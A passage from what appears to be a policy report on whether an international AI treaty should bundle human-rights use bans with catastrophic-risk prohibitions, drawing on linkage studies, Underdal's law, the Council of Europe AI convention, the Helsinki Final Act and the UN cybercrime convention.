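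Even a government that accepts the money may be unable to do what it promised in return. Poast describes the Obama administration's attempt to empty the prison at Guantánamo Bay. American officials asked Yemen to start a rehabilitation programme for Yemeni detainees, and Yemen's president asked how many dollars the United States would bring. The exchange failed because Yemen could not promise to hold the men for more than a few weeks. F2 could likewise take R's money and switch its cameras back on, so R would want to pay in instalments and check compliance before each one.

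Bargaining itself reduces what the parties gain. In the package with the payment, F2 and D each gain only 1, so both would drop out if the extra negotiations reduced each one's gain by more than that. Sebenius warned that his results might change if they accounted for transaction costs, unintended complexity, unforeseen connections between issues, and the amount of information negotiators would need.

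Trade and investment negotiations offer some evidence on how much complexity matters. In *What Can We Learn from Failed Negotiations?*, Konken and Lee expect talks on trade agreements to fail more often than talks on investment treaties, because trade agreements cover more issues and may include several countries, while investment treaties follow rigid templates. Their *Lessons from Failed BITs and PTAs* (2020) reports that about a third of American and Canadian attempts at investment treaties had failed, compared with about 42% of American and 50% of Canadian attempts at trade agreements. The difference fits the theory, but the two kinds of treaty differ in more than the number of issues, and Konken and Lee also blame elections that bring in governments with other preferences.

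### Trade offers in European alliance talks

A fair test of linkage has to include failed negotiations, which are much harder to find than treaties. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, tested whether an offer of trade cooperation made European military alliances more likely. He combined a database of alliance treaties with records of unsuccessful talks, which he collected from diplomatic histories. Governments often negotiate trade and alliances separately, so linking them is a choice.

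Poast's data for 1815 to 1945 cover 308 negotiations, of which 181 ended in agreement. The main analysis begins in 1860. Poast matched negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not, based on features such as army size, whether the countries were neighbours, and whether the talks took place around the time of a major crisis. *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, the doctoral dissertation behind this research, reports that an economic offer raised the probability of agreement by 36 percentage points.

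That is a large effect, but it is based on few offers. Only 20 of the 308 negotiations included an offer of trade or aid, and only 12 of these concerned trade. Historians may also have failed to record some offers made in talks that failed. When Poast allowed for such gaps, under what he considers minimal assumptions, the data could support an effect of at most 23 points.

The result may have another explanation. In an argument that Poast cites, the political scientist George Downs and colleagues suggest that states add issues to a treaty when they are already likely to agree on the main one. Matching can correct for army size and geography, but not for unrecorded friendliness between two governments. If governments offered trade mainly when a deal was already close, the true effect is even smaller.

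The most useful result for AI comes from the years before 1860, which Poast added in 2013. He estimates that trade offers in that period lowered the probability of agreement by 51 percentage points, though he warns that the sample is very small. He attributes this to governments not yet seeing free-trade agreements as valuable. Britain and France signed the first major one between European powers in 1860, and until then many on the continent suspected that free trade mainly served British interests. In 1816, for example, Spain wanted help against rebellions in its colonies. Britain would assist only if Spain opened the colonies to trade, and Spain refused. Adding a trade offer thus seems to have helped when the other side wanted it, and to have been useless or harmful when it did not.

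Linkage may also help an agreement last. The dissertation looks at buffer states, which are risky allies because they lie between two rivals that recently fought a war. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions were invaded and occupied less often than other buffer states, and their allies were less likely to break the terms opportunistically.

### Package rounds and farm trade

Poast tested whether states reach an agreement. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, tested whether linkage can make a government give way despite fierce domestic opposition. She studied American demands between 1970 and 1999 that Japan and the European Union open their agricultural markets.

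The working paper that preceded the article, Davis's *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions* (2001), sets out the method. She treated each product in each negotiation as a separate case, which gave her 153 cases for Japan and 114 for the EU. She sorted the outcomes into no, minor and major liberalisation, and scored how firmly each negotiation tied farming to other sectors. Talks on farm goods alone scored 0, loosely connected talks scored 1, the Tokyo Round of world trade talks (1973–1979) scored 2, and the Uruguay Round (1986–1994), with its single package, scored 3.

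With other factors held constant, moving from no linkage to the firmest kind raised the likelihood of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points (plus or minus 11) for Japan and by 41 points for the EU. The most severe American threats added 38 points for Japan and had no statistically significant effect on the EU. When several countries made the same demand of Japan, major liberalisation was 42 points less likely than when the United States acted alone. This suggests that a long list of signatories may not move a reluctant power unless it gets something in return.

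Davis attributes the effect of linkage to lobbying inside the country that has to make the concession. Farmers fight hard to keep protection, while manufacturers have little reason to argue about farming unless their own exports depend on a farm concession. In December 1991 Arthur Dunkel, head of the world trade body of the time, produced a single draft agreement covering all sectors. Japan's export association immediately endorsed it and pressed the government to be more flexible on agriculture, and in 1993 Japan ended its ban on rice imports. At an Asia-Pacific trade meeting in 1998, by contrast, each country could choose its own pace in each sector. Japanese business stayed largely silent, and Japan conceded nothing on fish.

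The Tokyo Round shows that putting subjects on the same agenda is not enough. It produced ten agreements that governments could choose among, and agriculture was a side issue, as Schoppa notes in *Agricultural Trade*, a review of Davis's book. In the Uruguay Round, the package became believable because governments acted on it. Latin American delegations walked out of a 1990 meeting in Brussels and refused to negotiate on anything unless the United States, Japan and the EU agreed to substantial farm reform.

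The size of Davis's estimates is somewhat uncertain because many of her cases come from a single negotiation. By her figures, the Uruguay Round accounts for about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones, and it supplies much of the top category. Anything else unusual about that round would look like an effect of linkage. Decisions about beef and rice in the same negotiation also influence each other, so 47 cases from one round provide less evidence than 47 separate negotiations would.

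### Whether the trade evidence applies to AI

In Poast's successful cases, the added issue was something the other side could want. A surveillance ban is a benefit to some governments and a burden to others. For D in the worked example, it resembles the offer of a trade treaty after 1860, while for F2 it is closer to Britain's demand that Spain open its colonies. The alliance evidence therefore supports using rights provisions to recruit governments that value them, but gives no reason to expect that they would attract a frontier power that does not.

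Davis's cases offer more hope of persuading a reluctant power, because Japan and the EU accepted painful terms on farming to get gains elsewhere. In an AI treaty, the catastrophic-risk prohibitions would have to provide those gains. But Japanese exporters could see which markets they stood to lose, and they had the money and contacts to lobby. Few organised groups make money when a catastrophe is prevented. AI developers are well organised, but they may oppose the prohibitions because these would restrict their own work. Lobbying also requires a government that listens to outside groups. Japan and the EU's members are democracies, but in China a business lobby might not be able to get the security services to give up surveillance.

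Unlike members of a trade agreement, members of a safety agreement cannot keep outsiders from enjoying its benefits. If other states stop building systems that might escape control, a country that never signed is safer as well. Suppose F2 would get a benefit of 2 from everyone else's restraint while remaining outside. Its outside option would then be 2 instead of zero, and R would have to pay it at least 4 to join the full package. That would leave R with 2, no more than it gets from C alone. The problem is less severe if F2's own models are a large part of the danger, because other states' restraint would then protect it less.

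The size of the negotiation also matters. The alliance negotiations involved two to five states, and most of Davis's cases concern one government's demands on another over a single product. More than a hundred countries took part in the Uruguay Round, so a very large package is possible, but the talks lasted over seven years. An AI agreement that took as long would have to regulate systems very different from those its drafters had in mind when talks began.

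The closest evidence on human rights also involves trade. Poast mentions a 2005 study in which Emilie Hafner-Burton found that governments respected human rights more when an agreement explicitly tied rights standards to trade preferences. Her study concerns how governments behave at home, not whether they agree to cooperate, and the benefit they received was market access. A government that wanted a surveillance ban from a frontier power could rely on this precedent only if it could offer something comparable. Catastrophic-risk prohibitions are a poor substitute, since a frontier power that wants them can try to negotiate them separately. Market access and advanced chips, which members can withhold from outsiders, are closer to the trade preferences in the study.

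## Whether a package sinks to its least demanding content

In the worked example, governments either adopted the ban on surveillance whole or left it out. Real negotiators can also weaken it, and critics of bundling expect them to weaken the rest of the agreement along with it. That expectation draws on the law of the least ambitious programme, which the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed in a 1980 book on fisheries.

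### Underdal's law and its premises

Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (2006), explain how Underdal derived the law. If states can regulate something only when all the significant parties agree, and they consider the regulation "only on its own merits", they will adopt only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Underdal based this on three assumptions, some of which fit AI diplomacy better than others.

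He assumed that a decision needs the consent of every state that will have to follow it. This is true of any AI treaty, since a treaty does not bind a state that never joins. In 1998 he added that only pivotal states have a real veto, because other states can sometimes go ahead without one that refuses. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, entered into force although the United States had repudiated it. The United States and China are both pivotal for a prohibition on uncontrolled self-replication, but neither is pivotal for a ban on social scoring, which can work without them. A bundle would therefore let a frontier power use its veto over self-replication to bargain over social scoring, where it would otherwise have no veto.

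Underdal also assumed that governments judge proposals rationally, by their expected consequences. Governments probably try to, but their expectations about AI can change within months, as President Trump's recent talks on guardrails suggest. A ranking of governments from keen to reluctant may therefore be out of date before negotiations end.

The remaining assumption is that states care only about their own gains. This is doubtful for both halves of an AI bundle. Frontier rivals may reject a limit that makes both safer if one expects the other to gain more, which would make the outcome even weaker than the law predicts. Rights-minded governments want to protect people in other countries and may accept losses to do so, which could make the outcome stronger.

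Underdal's law applies when states consider a regulation "only on its own merits". Linkage removes that condition, so the law by itself is not an argument against bundling. Underdal also acknowledged that arguments, side payments and political pressure can move a reluctant party.

The law is also hard to apply to an agreement with two halves. Hovi and Sprinz call a programme more ambitious if it has more parties, more issues, stricter rules or a stronger international authority, other things being equal. They concede that it may be unclear how to rank a programme with more issues against one with stricter rules, and this difficulty could arise in choosing between a bundle and a narrow safety treaty. The least enthusiastic government may also differ between the two halves. In the worked example, it is the frontier power F2 for the use bans (U) and the developing bloc D for the catastrophic-risk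 prohibitions (C).

### Where the law does not hold

Hovi and Sprinz describe four limits to the law, and AI negotiators could make use of only some of them.

States sometimes decide by majority vote, but in a database of environmental agreements that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus was the formal rule in 47% of cases and the working practice in 79%. European governments negotiating over catalytic converters in the late 1980s could not agree on small cars while each had a veto, but they agreed on an ambitious policy after changing to majority voting. In AI diplomacy, the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons run by consensus, while the UN General Assembly votes. But a majority at a treaty conference, unlike one in the European Union, cannot bind the minority, so the law of the least ambitious program still applies if the agreement needs the least enthusiastic state.

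The law also assumes that if talks fail, each state acts on its own. This fits a first AI treaty, because no global prohibition exists yet, but it would not fit later attempts to amend one. When a rule stays in force until the members agree to remove it, the member that most wants the rule can block its repeal. In 1990 any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have prevented the economic sanctions against Iraq, but once the Council had imposed them, no member could lift them alone. A strong AI prohibition would be similarly hard to repeal, unless its members could easily withdraw, but a weak one would be equally hard to strengthen.

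A unanimity rule can also protect demanding provisions. In 1996 and 1997 Britain proposed limits on the effects of the European Court of Justice's rulings, but failed because it could not get even near-unanimous support. States that want strong provisions can also veto a text they consider too weak. If they would rather have no agreement than a weak one, and the reluctant states would rather have a strong agreement than none, the strong agreement is the likely result. In AI talks, the difficulty is making the threat of a veto believable, as the majority's retreat in Geneva showed.

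The order of decisions can also matter. Suppose one state wants a strict text and another wants a mild one, but each prefers either text to nothing. If they vote on the strict text first, the second state can veto it, knowing that the first will then accept the mild one. If they vote on the mild text first, the first state can veto it for the same reason, and the strict text wins. Treaty negotiators usually amend a single draft instead of voting on rival drafts in turn, so voting order has little direct relevance to AI agreements. However, a chair who can present a final take-it-or-leave-it text has power similar to that of someone who sets the voting order.

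### Reluctant states, large memberships and hostage-taking

People who warn that a bundle will sink to the lowest common denominator may have any of three different claims in mind.

Underdal's claim is about the least willing state. It applies even to two governments discussing a single issue, so it is as much a problem for a narrow safety treaty between Washington and Beijing as for a bundle.

A separate claim is that the more states an agreement includes, the less it can demand of each. Scholars call this the breadth–depth trade-off, and George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued for it in 1998. They saw an advantage in starting with the keenest states and admitting others later. Michael Gilligan replied in 2004 that the trade-off depends on assuming that all members adopt the same policy. If states may take on different commitments, a reluctant newcomer can make a weak one without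 reducing what the others do.

Gilligan's reply applies more to use bans than to catastrophic-risk prohibitions. One country could ban all facial recognition by police while another banned only real-time use, and each would still protect its own residents. But if one frontier power accepted only a loose limit on self-replication, its rival would have less reason to accept a strict one.

Who the members are may also matter more than how many there are. Hovi and Sprinz compare Underdal's law with the theory of veto players, actors whose consent is necessary for any change. Adding a veto player can make change harder but never easier, and the further apart the players' aims are, the less room they have to agree. Sixty additional developing countries might therefore not reduce a bundle's depth if no single one of them could block the treaty.

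The hostage claim is that governments agree on one part of a package, but their dispute over the other delays, weakens or blocks both. It applies only to agreements with more than one part, and it is the only one of the three claims that counts against bundling itself.

### A surveillance ban of adjustable strength

Compensating a reluctant state's allies can move that state even when it has a veto. In the 1980s, European negotiations on pollution from large combustion plants required unanimity, and Britain was the least ambitious party. Other governments compensated the states that had sided with Britain. This left Britain isolated, and it chose to make concessions.

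Linkage can have the same effect without money. In the worked example, let governments adopt U at any strength s between 0 (no ban) and 1 (a full ban), and suppose that each party's gain or loss from U changes in proportion. C stays at full strength. F2 gains 3 from C and loses 5s from U, so it stays only if

$$3-5s \ge 0, \quad \text{or} \quad s \le 0.6$$

D loses 1 from C and gains 2s from U, so it joins only if

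$$-1+2s \ge 0, \quad \text{or} \quad s \ge 0.5$$

| Strength of U | F1 | F2 | R | D | Who joins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | +3.2 | +1.0 | +3.6 | −0.2 | F1, F2, R |
| 0.5 | +3.0 | +0.5 | +4.0 | 0 | All four |
| 0.6 | +2.8 | 0 | +4.4 | +0.2 | All four |
| 0.7 | +2.6 | −0.5 | +4.8 | +0.4 | F1, R, D |
| 1.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | +6.0 | +1.0 | F1, R, D |

All four governments accept the package only when the strength of the ban, s, is between 0.5 and 0.6. If they negotiated U separately, F2 would accept no ban, as the law predicts. In the package, it accepts a ban of up to 0.6 to get C. D would reject C alone but accepts it at full strength in exchange for a ban of at least 0.5. Both provisions therefore end up stronger than the law would predict if the four negotiated them separately.

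Only the rights half is diluted. F2 wants a strong C, and weakening it would only make F2 less willing to tolerate U. D's minimum prevents U from being diluted further. If the frontier powers did not need D, they could push s below 0.5, and R, the rights-minded bloc, would still gain from signing.

R might even choose dilution. Raising U from 0.6 to full strength would raise R's payoff by 1.6 but lower F2's by 2, so R would rather accept the weaker ban than compensate F2 for the full one.

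Small changes in the numbers can make an agreement impossible. If D lost more than 1.2 from C instead of 1, no strength of U would satisfy both D and F2. The frontier powers would still prefer C alone, so they would accept even a ban of 0.5 only if they needed the other parties.

### When the catastrophic-risk half weakens instead

C could be the half that is weakened if a pivotal party objected to it and the supporters of U refused to compromise. Suppose D loses 3 from C at full strength, perhaps because it would have to license and inspect its data centres. R insists on U at full strength and pays F2 to accept it. D gains only 2 from U, so it will accept C at no more than two-thirds strength. At that level, F2 gains 2 from C and loses 5 from U, so a payment of 3 is enough to keep it in the agreement. All four parties can then join an agreement with a full surveillance ban and weakened safety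 rules.

C could also weaken without anyone objecting to it, through clauses that apply to the whole treaty. A government that wants to protect its surveillance programmes may ask for a general national-security exemption instead of a change to the surveillance article. The exemption would then cover a military laboratory that trains dangerous models as well. Suppose that every point of strength such a clause takes from U also takes half a point from C, which leaves C at a strength of (1 + s)/2. With the original values, F2's condition becomes

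$$3\left(\frac{1+s}{2}\right)-5s \ge 0, \quad \text{or} \quad s \le 0.43$$

D now joins if s is at least 0.33. All four parties can still agree, but U is weaker than before and C falls to about 70% of its full strength. F2 demands a deeper cut in U because the exemption also reduces the benefit F2 wanted from C. If the clause weakened both halves equally, F2 would lose from the package at every strength above zero.

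Whether a surveillance dispute damages the safety rules therefore depends largely on where negotiators make concessions. Changes to the surveillance article do not affect C, but changes to scope, exemptions or enforcement may.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Negotiators have already weakened one binding AI treaty in public view, the Framework Convention on AI. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024. The EU and eleven non-member states also took part in the two years of drafting, according to ANSA's *Council of Europe adopts first AI treaty* (2024). Five were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), and the rest were Australia, Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan and the United States. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*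 (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) notes that no African state negotiated the text. Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final.

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022) would have banned social scoring that decides access to essential services and leads to unjustified or unrelated penalties. It would also have banned public authorities from using AI with biometrics, such as facial images, to identify people or infer their emotions. Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023) contained neither ban. The version that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 was weaker still on several points.

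| Subject | June 2022 draft | January 2023 draft | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use bans | Social scoring and biometric identification banned | No named bans; states must make bans legally possible | No named bans; states must "assess the need" for them |
| Private companies | Covered | Covered | Each state applies the treaty's obligations to them or takes "other appropriate measures" |
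| Security | Only national defence excluded | Only national defence excluded | National defence excluded; states need not apply the treaty to activities that protect national security |
| Research | Covered | Covered | Excluded until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Reservations | Forbidden | Forbidden | Some allowed |

The duty to assess the need for a ban applies only to uses that a state considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but the Council of Europe's summary presents the duty as the treaty's provision on "red lines".

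This comparison somewhat overstates how much governments gave up. The committee's chair wrote the first two drafts, and states had not agreed to either. The biometric ban, read literally, would also have covered automatic passport gates, so some narrowing would have been sensible.

The available evidence does not show who had the bans removed. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, finds that the public records of the ten plenary sessions do not reveal individual states' positions. The smaller drafting group met confidentially.

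Much more is known about the dispute over private companies. *From EU's AI ambitions at risk as US pushes to water down* (2023), a repost of a Euractiv article, describes an American-led push in June 2023 to exclude them from the treaty. The dispute stalled the talks at a plenary meeting in January 2024, two months before the deadline. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies. The American side wanted the treaty to cover a country's companies only if its government opted in, while the EU wanted to cover them by default and let governments opt out.

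Underdal's original premise of unanimity does not explain why this threat worked, because the United States, Canada and Japan had no vote at the Council of Europe (CADE, *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*). Their leverage came from the value of their signatures. European governments wanted American support because the leading AI companies are in the United States, as Squire Patton Boggs (2024) explains, but they also feared that exempting those companies would fundamentally weaken the treaty. In Underdal's later terms, they treated the United States as pivotal. The compromise lets each state choose how to cover companies and requires it to declare that choice when it signs or ratifies.

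The national-security exemption had wider support. ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, which reproduces an open letter from civil-society groups, notes that the EU's own AI Act contains a similar exemption. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the convention's exemption "blanket" and says it applies whatever type of organisation carries out the activity. The final text states an understanding that exempt activities will comply with international human-rights law, but governments need not apply the convention's own rules on risk assessment and remedies to those activities.

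Negotiators may have got little in return for these concessions. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, but only the EU had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe members (Council of Europe, 2025). The EU is not a member, so all three of those are still missing. The United States signed on the first day but has not ratified. Of the five Latin American negotiators, only Uruguay has signed. Nobody can know whether a stricter text would have done better, but weakening the text did not guarantee quick ratification.

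### Bundling or wide membership

The convention contains no catastrophic-risk prohibitions, so its history cannot show that rights provisions weaken safety provisions. If anything, the January 2024 stalemate shows that a single dispute can hold up a whole treaty, even one with only one broad subject.

The evidence that wide membership weakened the convention is better but far from conclusive. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly acknowledged that the provisions were general and abstract because the drafters had to accommodate diverse legal and political traditions. In the same period, the 27 EU states adopted binding bans on social scoring and several kinds of biometric surveillance. The breadth–depth trade-off would predict this difference, but the EU also has majority voting, strong courts and decades of shared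 law, any of which could explain its stricter rules. The United States and the other observers had been in the talks since early 2022, so the arrival of new members did not weaken the text.

Some of the generality was deliberate. In 2020, before the negotiations began, a feasibility study presented the option of a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and leaves states considerable freedom in applying them. Stoyanova reports that this approach was expected to make states more willing to join, and to avoid detailed duties that might be premature and rigid rules that could obstruct innovation. She concludes that the drafters lowered the level of protection, but argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weak.

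The choice over private companies supports Gilligan's reply to the breadth–depth argument. Norway declared that it would apply the treaty's obligations to private companies in full. The EU will do so through its AI Act, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". Ukraine's lighter commitment did not reduce Norway's. But the bans on social scoring and biometric identification disappeared for everyone, although willing states might have kept them as a stricter option.

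Governments also write weak AI rules when they have no foreign partner to satisfy. Schwab and colleagues studied the rules for general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. International commitments on AI are also mostly non-binding, according to Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

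The convention's clause on companies most likely exists because European governments wanted the United States to join. That would fit the version of Underdal's law in which only pivotal states have a veto. Why the named bans were dropped remains unexplained, and the security exemption probably suited governments on both sides of the Atlantic.

The convention's weakest clauses would have seriously weakened catastrophic-risk prohibitions in the same treaty. Private companies build most of the advanced models, so a state that chose "other appropriate measures" could have avoided applying the prohibitions to them directly. The security exemption would have let states exclude some government projects. The research exemption could have been the most harmful, because a system might copy itself or escape control during development, before it is "available for use". Developers would have had to argue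 over whether the exception for risky testing applied. All this would have happened even if none of the negotiating governments opposed safety rules, as long as they wrote one set of scope clauses for both halves of the treaty.

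## What happened when past agreements tied rights to security

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the UN Convention against Cybercrime of 2024 and the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement of 2025 each joined security to human rights or to a fairer sharing of benefits, unlike the Council of Europe's AI convention. A statistical study of human-rights clauses in trade agreements adds evidence on whether governments comply. The same four questions apply to all of these agreements: who joined because of the added content, who left or threatened to, what negotiators weakened, and what lasted.

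### Borders and human rights at Helsinki

The Soviet Union had been asking for a European security conference since 1954. It wanted other governments to accept the borders left by the Second World War, including Poland's western frontier and the line dividing Germany, which no general peace treaty had settled. Before they would attend, NATO members required an agreement on Berlin, which they got in 1971, and parallel talks on cutting troops in Central Europe. Once the conference began, the nine members of the European Community pressed for commitments on human rights and on contact between people across the East–West divide. President Nixon and Henry Kissinger took much less interest in these commitments.

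The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) ran from July 1973 to August 1975, when 35 states signed a single document, *The Helsinki Final Act* (1975). Its declaration of principles lists the inviolability of frontiers third, non-intervention in internal affairs sixth, and respect for human rights seventh. Other chapters cover trade and humanitarian matters such as reuniting families, travel and access to foreign newspapers. A government could not sign only the part on frontiers.

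The conference decided by consensus, and in July 1975 Malta alone held it up until the others accepted its wording on the Mediterranean.

Negotiators weakened both halves of the bargain, on human rights and on frontiers. Governments promised to treat applications to reunite families "in a positive and humanitarian spirit", which did not oblige them to approve any. Moscow could also cite the principle of non-intervention against foreign critics. On frontiers, West Germany secured a sentence allowing states to change them peacefully and by agreement, and the United States still refused to recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. The two disputes were separate, and there is little sign that the argument over human rights weakened the text on frontiers.

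In the closing clause of the *Final Act* (1975), the signatories noted the "high political significance" they attached to the results and declared their determination to act on them, but the Act was not a treaty and created no legal obligation. That made the human-rights text easier for Moscow to accept. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that some Politburo members objected to the humanitarian provisions. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko reassured them that the Soviet government would remain master in its own house.

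No government walked out of the Helsinki talks over human rights. Schlager Group's *Helsinki Final Act* names Albania and Andorra as the European states that did not sign, and Albania had rejected the conference from the start. Western European governments signed partly because they gained the human-rights provisions in return for accepting the frontiers. The Soviet Union signed despite those provisions, but it would probably have refused a binding version with inspections, so Helsinki is weak evidence about how a government would respond to an enforceable ban on surveillance.

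The Helsinki Final Act changed how dissidents worked. Soviet newspapers printed the full text, and in May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to document violations of it. Similar groups followed in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. In January 1977 the Czechoslovak dissidents of Charter 77 cited the Final Act in their founding declaration. The signatories had also agreed to hold review meetings, where Western diplomats could ask about prisoners by name. In *The Helsinki Effect* (2001), the political scientist Daniel Thomas argued that the Final Act's human-rights norms helped bring down Communist rule. The historian Sarah Snyder later traced how activists, members of the US Congress and diplomats used the review meetings to keep pressing Communist governments on human rights.

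For about ten years, however, the Soviet government did not become less repressive. It arrested Orlov in February 1977 and sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. The Moscow group dissolved itself in 1982, when nearly all its members were in prison, in exile or abroad. The first review meeting, in Belgrade, ended in 1978 with a document that did not mention human rights.

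Dissent had other sources. Soviet activists had been circulating an underground human-rights bulletin since 1968, and the Polish opposition grew out of strikes over food prices. The rapid changes after 1985 owed much to Mikhail Gorbachev and a failing economy. There is good evidence that Helsinki gave dissidents a better argument and more foreign support, but these other causes make the claim that it helped end Communist rule much more open to dispute.

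A surveillance ban could work in the same slow way if citizens cited it against a government that ignored it. This would be too slow for a ban on uncontrolled self-replication, because a single violation might cause the catastrophe.

### Human-rights safeguards in the cybercrime convention

The UN cybercrime negotiations were mainly about police powers, with human rights added to them. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* traces the idea for a treaty to a draft that Russia presented in 2016 at a forum held under the auspices of its security service, the FSB. The Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention already covered cybercrime and required its 82 parties to protect human rights, and Russia never signed it.

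The new convention gives investigators in one country a legal way to get electronic evidence from another, and to have criminal proceeds frozen or seized there. Each party must be able to intercept internet traffic in real time, or make service providers do it. Western and many Latin American states feared that governments would use these powers against critics, so they sought a short list of crimes and explicit safeguards.

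Iran led the opposition to the safeguards. At a session in January 2024, it argued that human rights did not belong in a crime treaty and pointed out that the UN's corruption convention does not refer to any human-rights treaties. According to GI-TOC (2024), a research organisation that studies organised crime, 13 states supported Iran, including Russia, China, India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. The committee's chair also described the convention as a criminal-justice instrument. CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime* summarises its purpose as prohibiting conduct by individuals rather than regulating states. The safeguards were so contentious because they do regulate states, and a ban on mass surveillance by governments would regulate states almost entirely.

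The voting rule was very different from the one at Helsinki. If efforts to reach consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could decide matters of substance, as Digital Watch notes. In August 2024, when the chair proposed to approve the text by consensus, Iran objected and demanded votes on deleting particular provisions. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) records the results:

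| Proposed deletion | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article 6(2), the general human-rights clause | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| The words "and without right" in the offence on child sexual abuse material | 44 | 98 | 11 |
| A paragraph letting states narrow that offence | 51 | 94 | 10 |
| The words "and without right" in the offence on sharing intimate images | 38 | 99 | 13 |

Russia and India voted to delete the general clause, and China abstained. The United States, Brazil, South Africa, Ghana and Bangladesh voted to keep it. Roughly twice as many countries voted to delete limits on particular offences as voted to delete the general statement about rights. Those offences are unusually divisive because they involve sexual morality, but governments may also find a general promise easier to accept than a specific restriction. Iran also failed to remove safeguards from Article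 24. The committee then approved the whole text unanimously, and The Record describes Russia's support as a surprise.

Adopting the convention by vote required a two-thirds majority, so the 102 states that voted to keep the general clause could have blocked any text without it. They did not have to offer Iran anything in exchange. Countries that want a surveillance ban in an AI treaty could use their votes in the same way, but their votes could not make a frontier power join.

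#### What survived and what negotiators weakened

The clause that Iran wanted to delete came from a Canadian proposal and begins, "Nothing in this Convention shall be interpreted as permitting suppression of human rights". In *The final call*, Walker and Oliveira (2024) consider it the convention's strongest protection against abuse because it applies to every chapter. Article 40(22), which New Zealand proposed, lets a state refuse a request for help if it has substantial grounds to believe the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, race or sex. Article 24 requires safeguards such as independent review, including in investigations carried out for another country.

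Several of these protections are weaker than they look. Article 24 relies heavily on each state's own law, so a person's protection depends on the courts of the investigating country. Costa Rica wanted a right to refuse help in cases of political offences but did not get it. States may exempt children who make sexual images of themselves from prosecution, but do not have to. The digital-rights group EFF objects more broadly that most of the investigative powers are mandatory, while each state decides how to apply the safeguards.

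Supporters of safeguards also lost the argument over scope. Canada and New Zealand tried to limit cooperation to the crimes listed in the convention, but the final text lets states share electronic evidence on any crime punishable by at least four years in prison. Some governments punish peaceful criticism that severely. Walker and Oliveira conclude that many countries got the wide scope for collecting data that they mainly wanted. Civil-society groups worried that the security provisions were strong despite the rights provisions. Many of these groups, along with large technology companies, opposed the final text even though it contained more human-rights language than earlier UN crime treaties.

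#### Who has signed and ratified

The General Assembly adopted the UN Cybercrime Convention in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025, according to UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime. Tennant, writing for GI-TOC, reports that 72 countries signed it there. The total had risen to 96 by 4 December 2026, according to Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). Only three countries have ratified the convention, which needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom have signed, but the United States has not.

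The signatures suggest that the general clause drove few governments away. By late September 2026, 13 of the 23 states that had tried to delete the clause had signed the convention, including Russia, India and Iran, as had 50 of the 102 that had voted to keep it. These counts come from the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* and include the later signatories it lists. China, which abstained in the vote, signed on the first day. Canada and New Zealand had both fought for safeguards. Canada did not sign until July 2026, and New Zealand had not signed by the end of September.

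None of the three states that have ratified voted to keep the clause. Qatar and Viet Nam abstained, and the record of the vote does not list Azerbaijan. None of the three has entered a reservation to Article 6, but Qatar excluded all three articles on child sexual abuse and intimate images because it considers those articles contrary to Islamic law and its social values. Again, a government accepted the general clause but rejected specific provisions.

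This has two plausible explanations. Governments may have wanted the investigative powers enough to accept real limits on how they use them. Or they may have expected the limits to have little effect, since each state interprets them under its own law and the convention's procedure for reviewing compliance is weak. The second explanation is probably more accurate for Iran, which fought the clause until the last day and still signed in Hanoi.

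The convention's supporters and opponents still disagree about its contents. In January 2026, states failed to agree on how civil-society groups may take part in the body that will oversee it. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that one disputed point is whether these groups may refer to the situation in a particular country. If they can't, it would be hard for them to present evidence of abuse.

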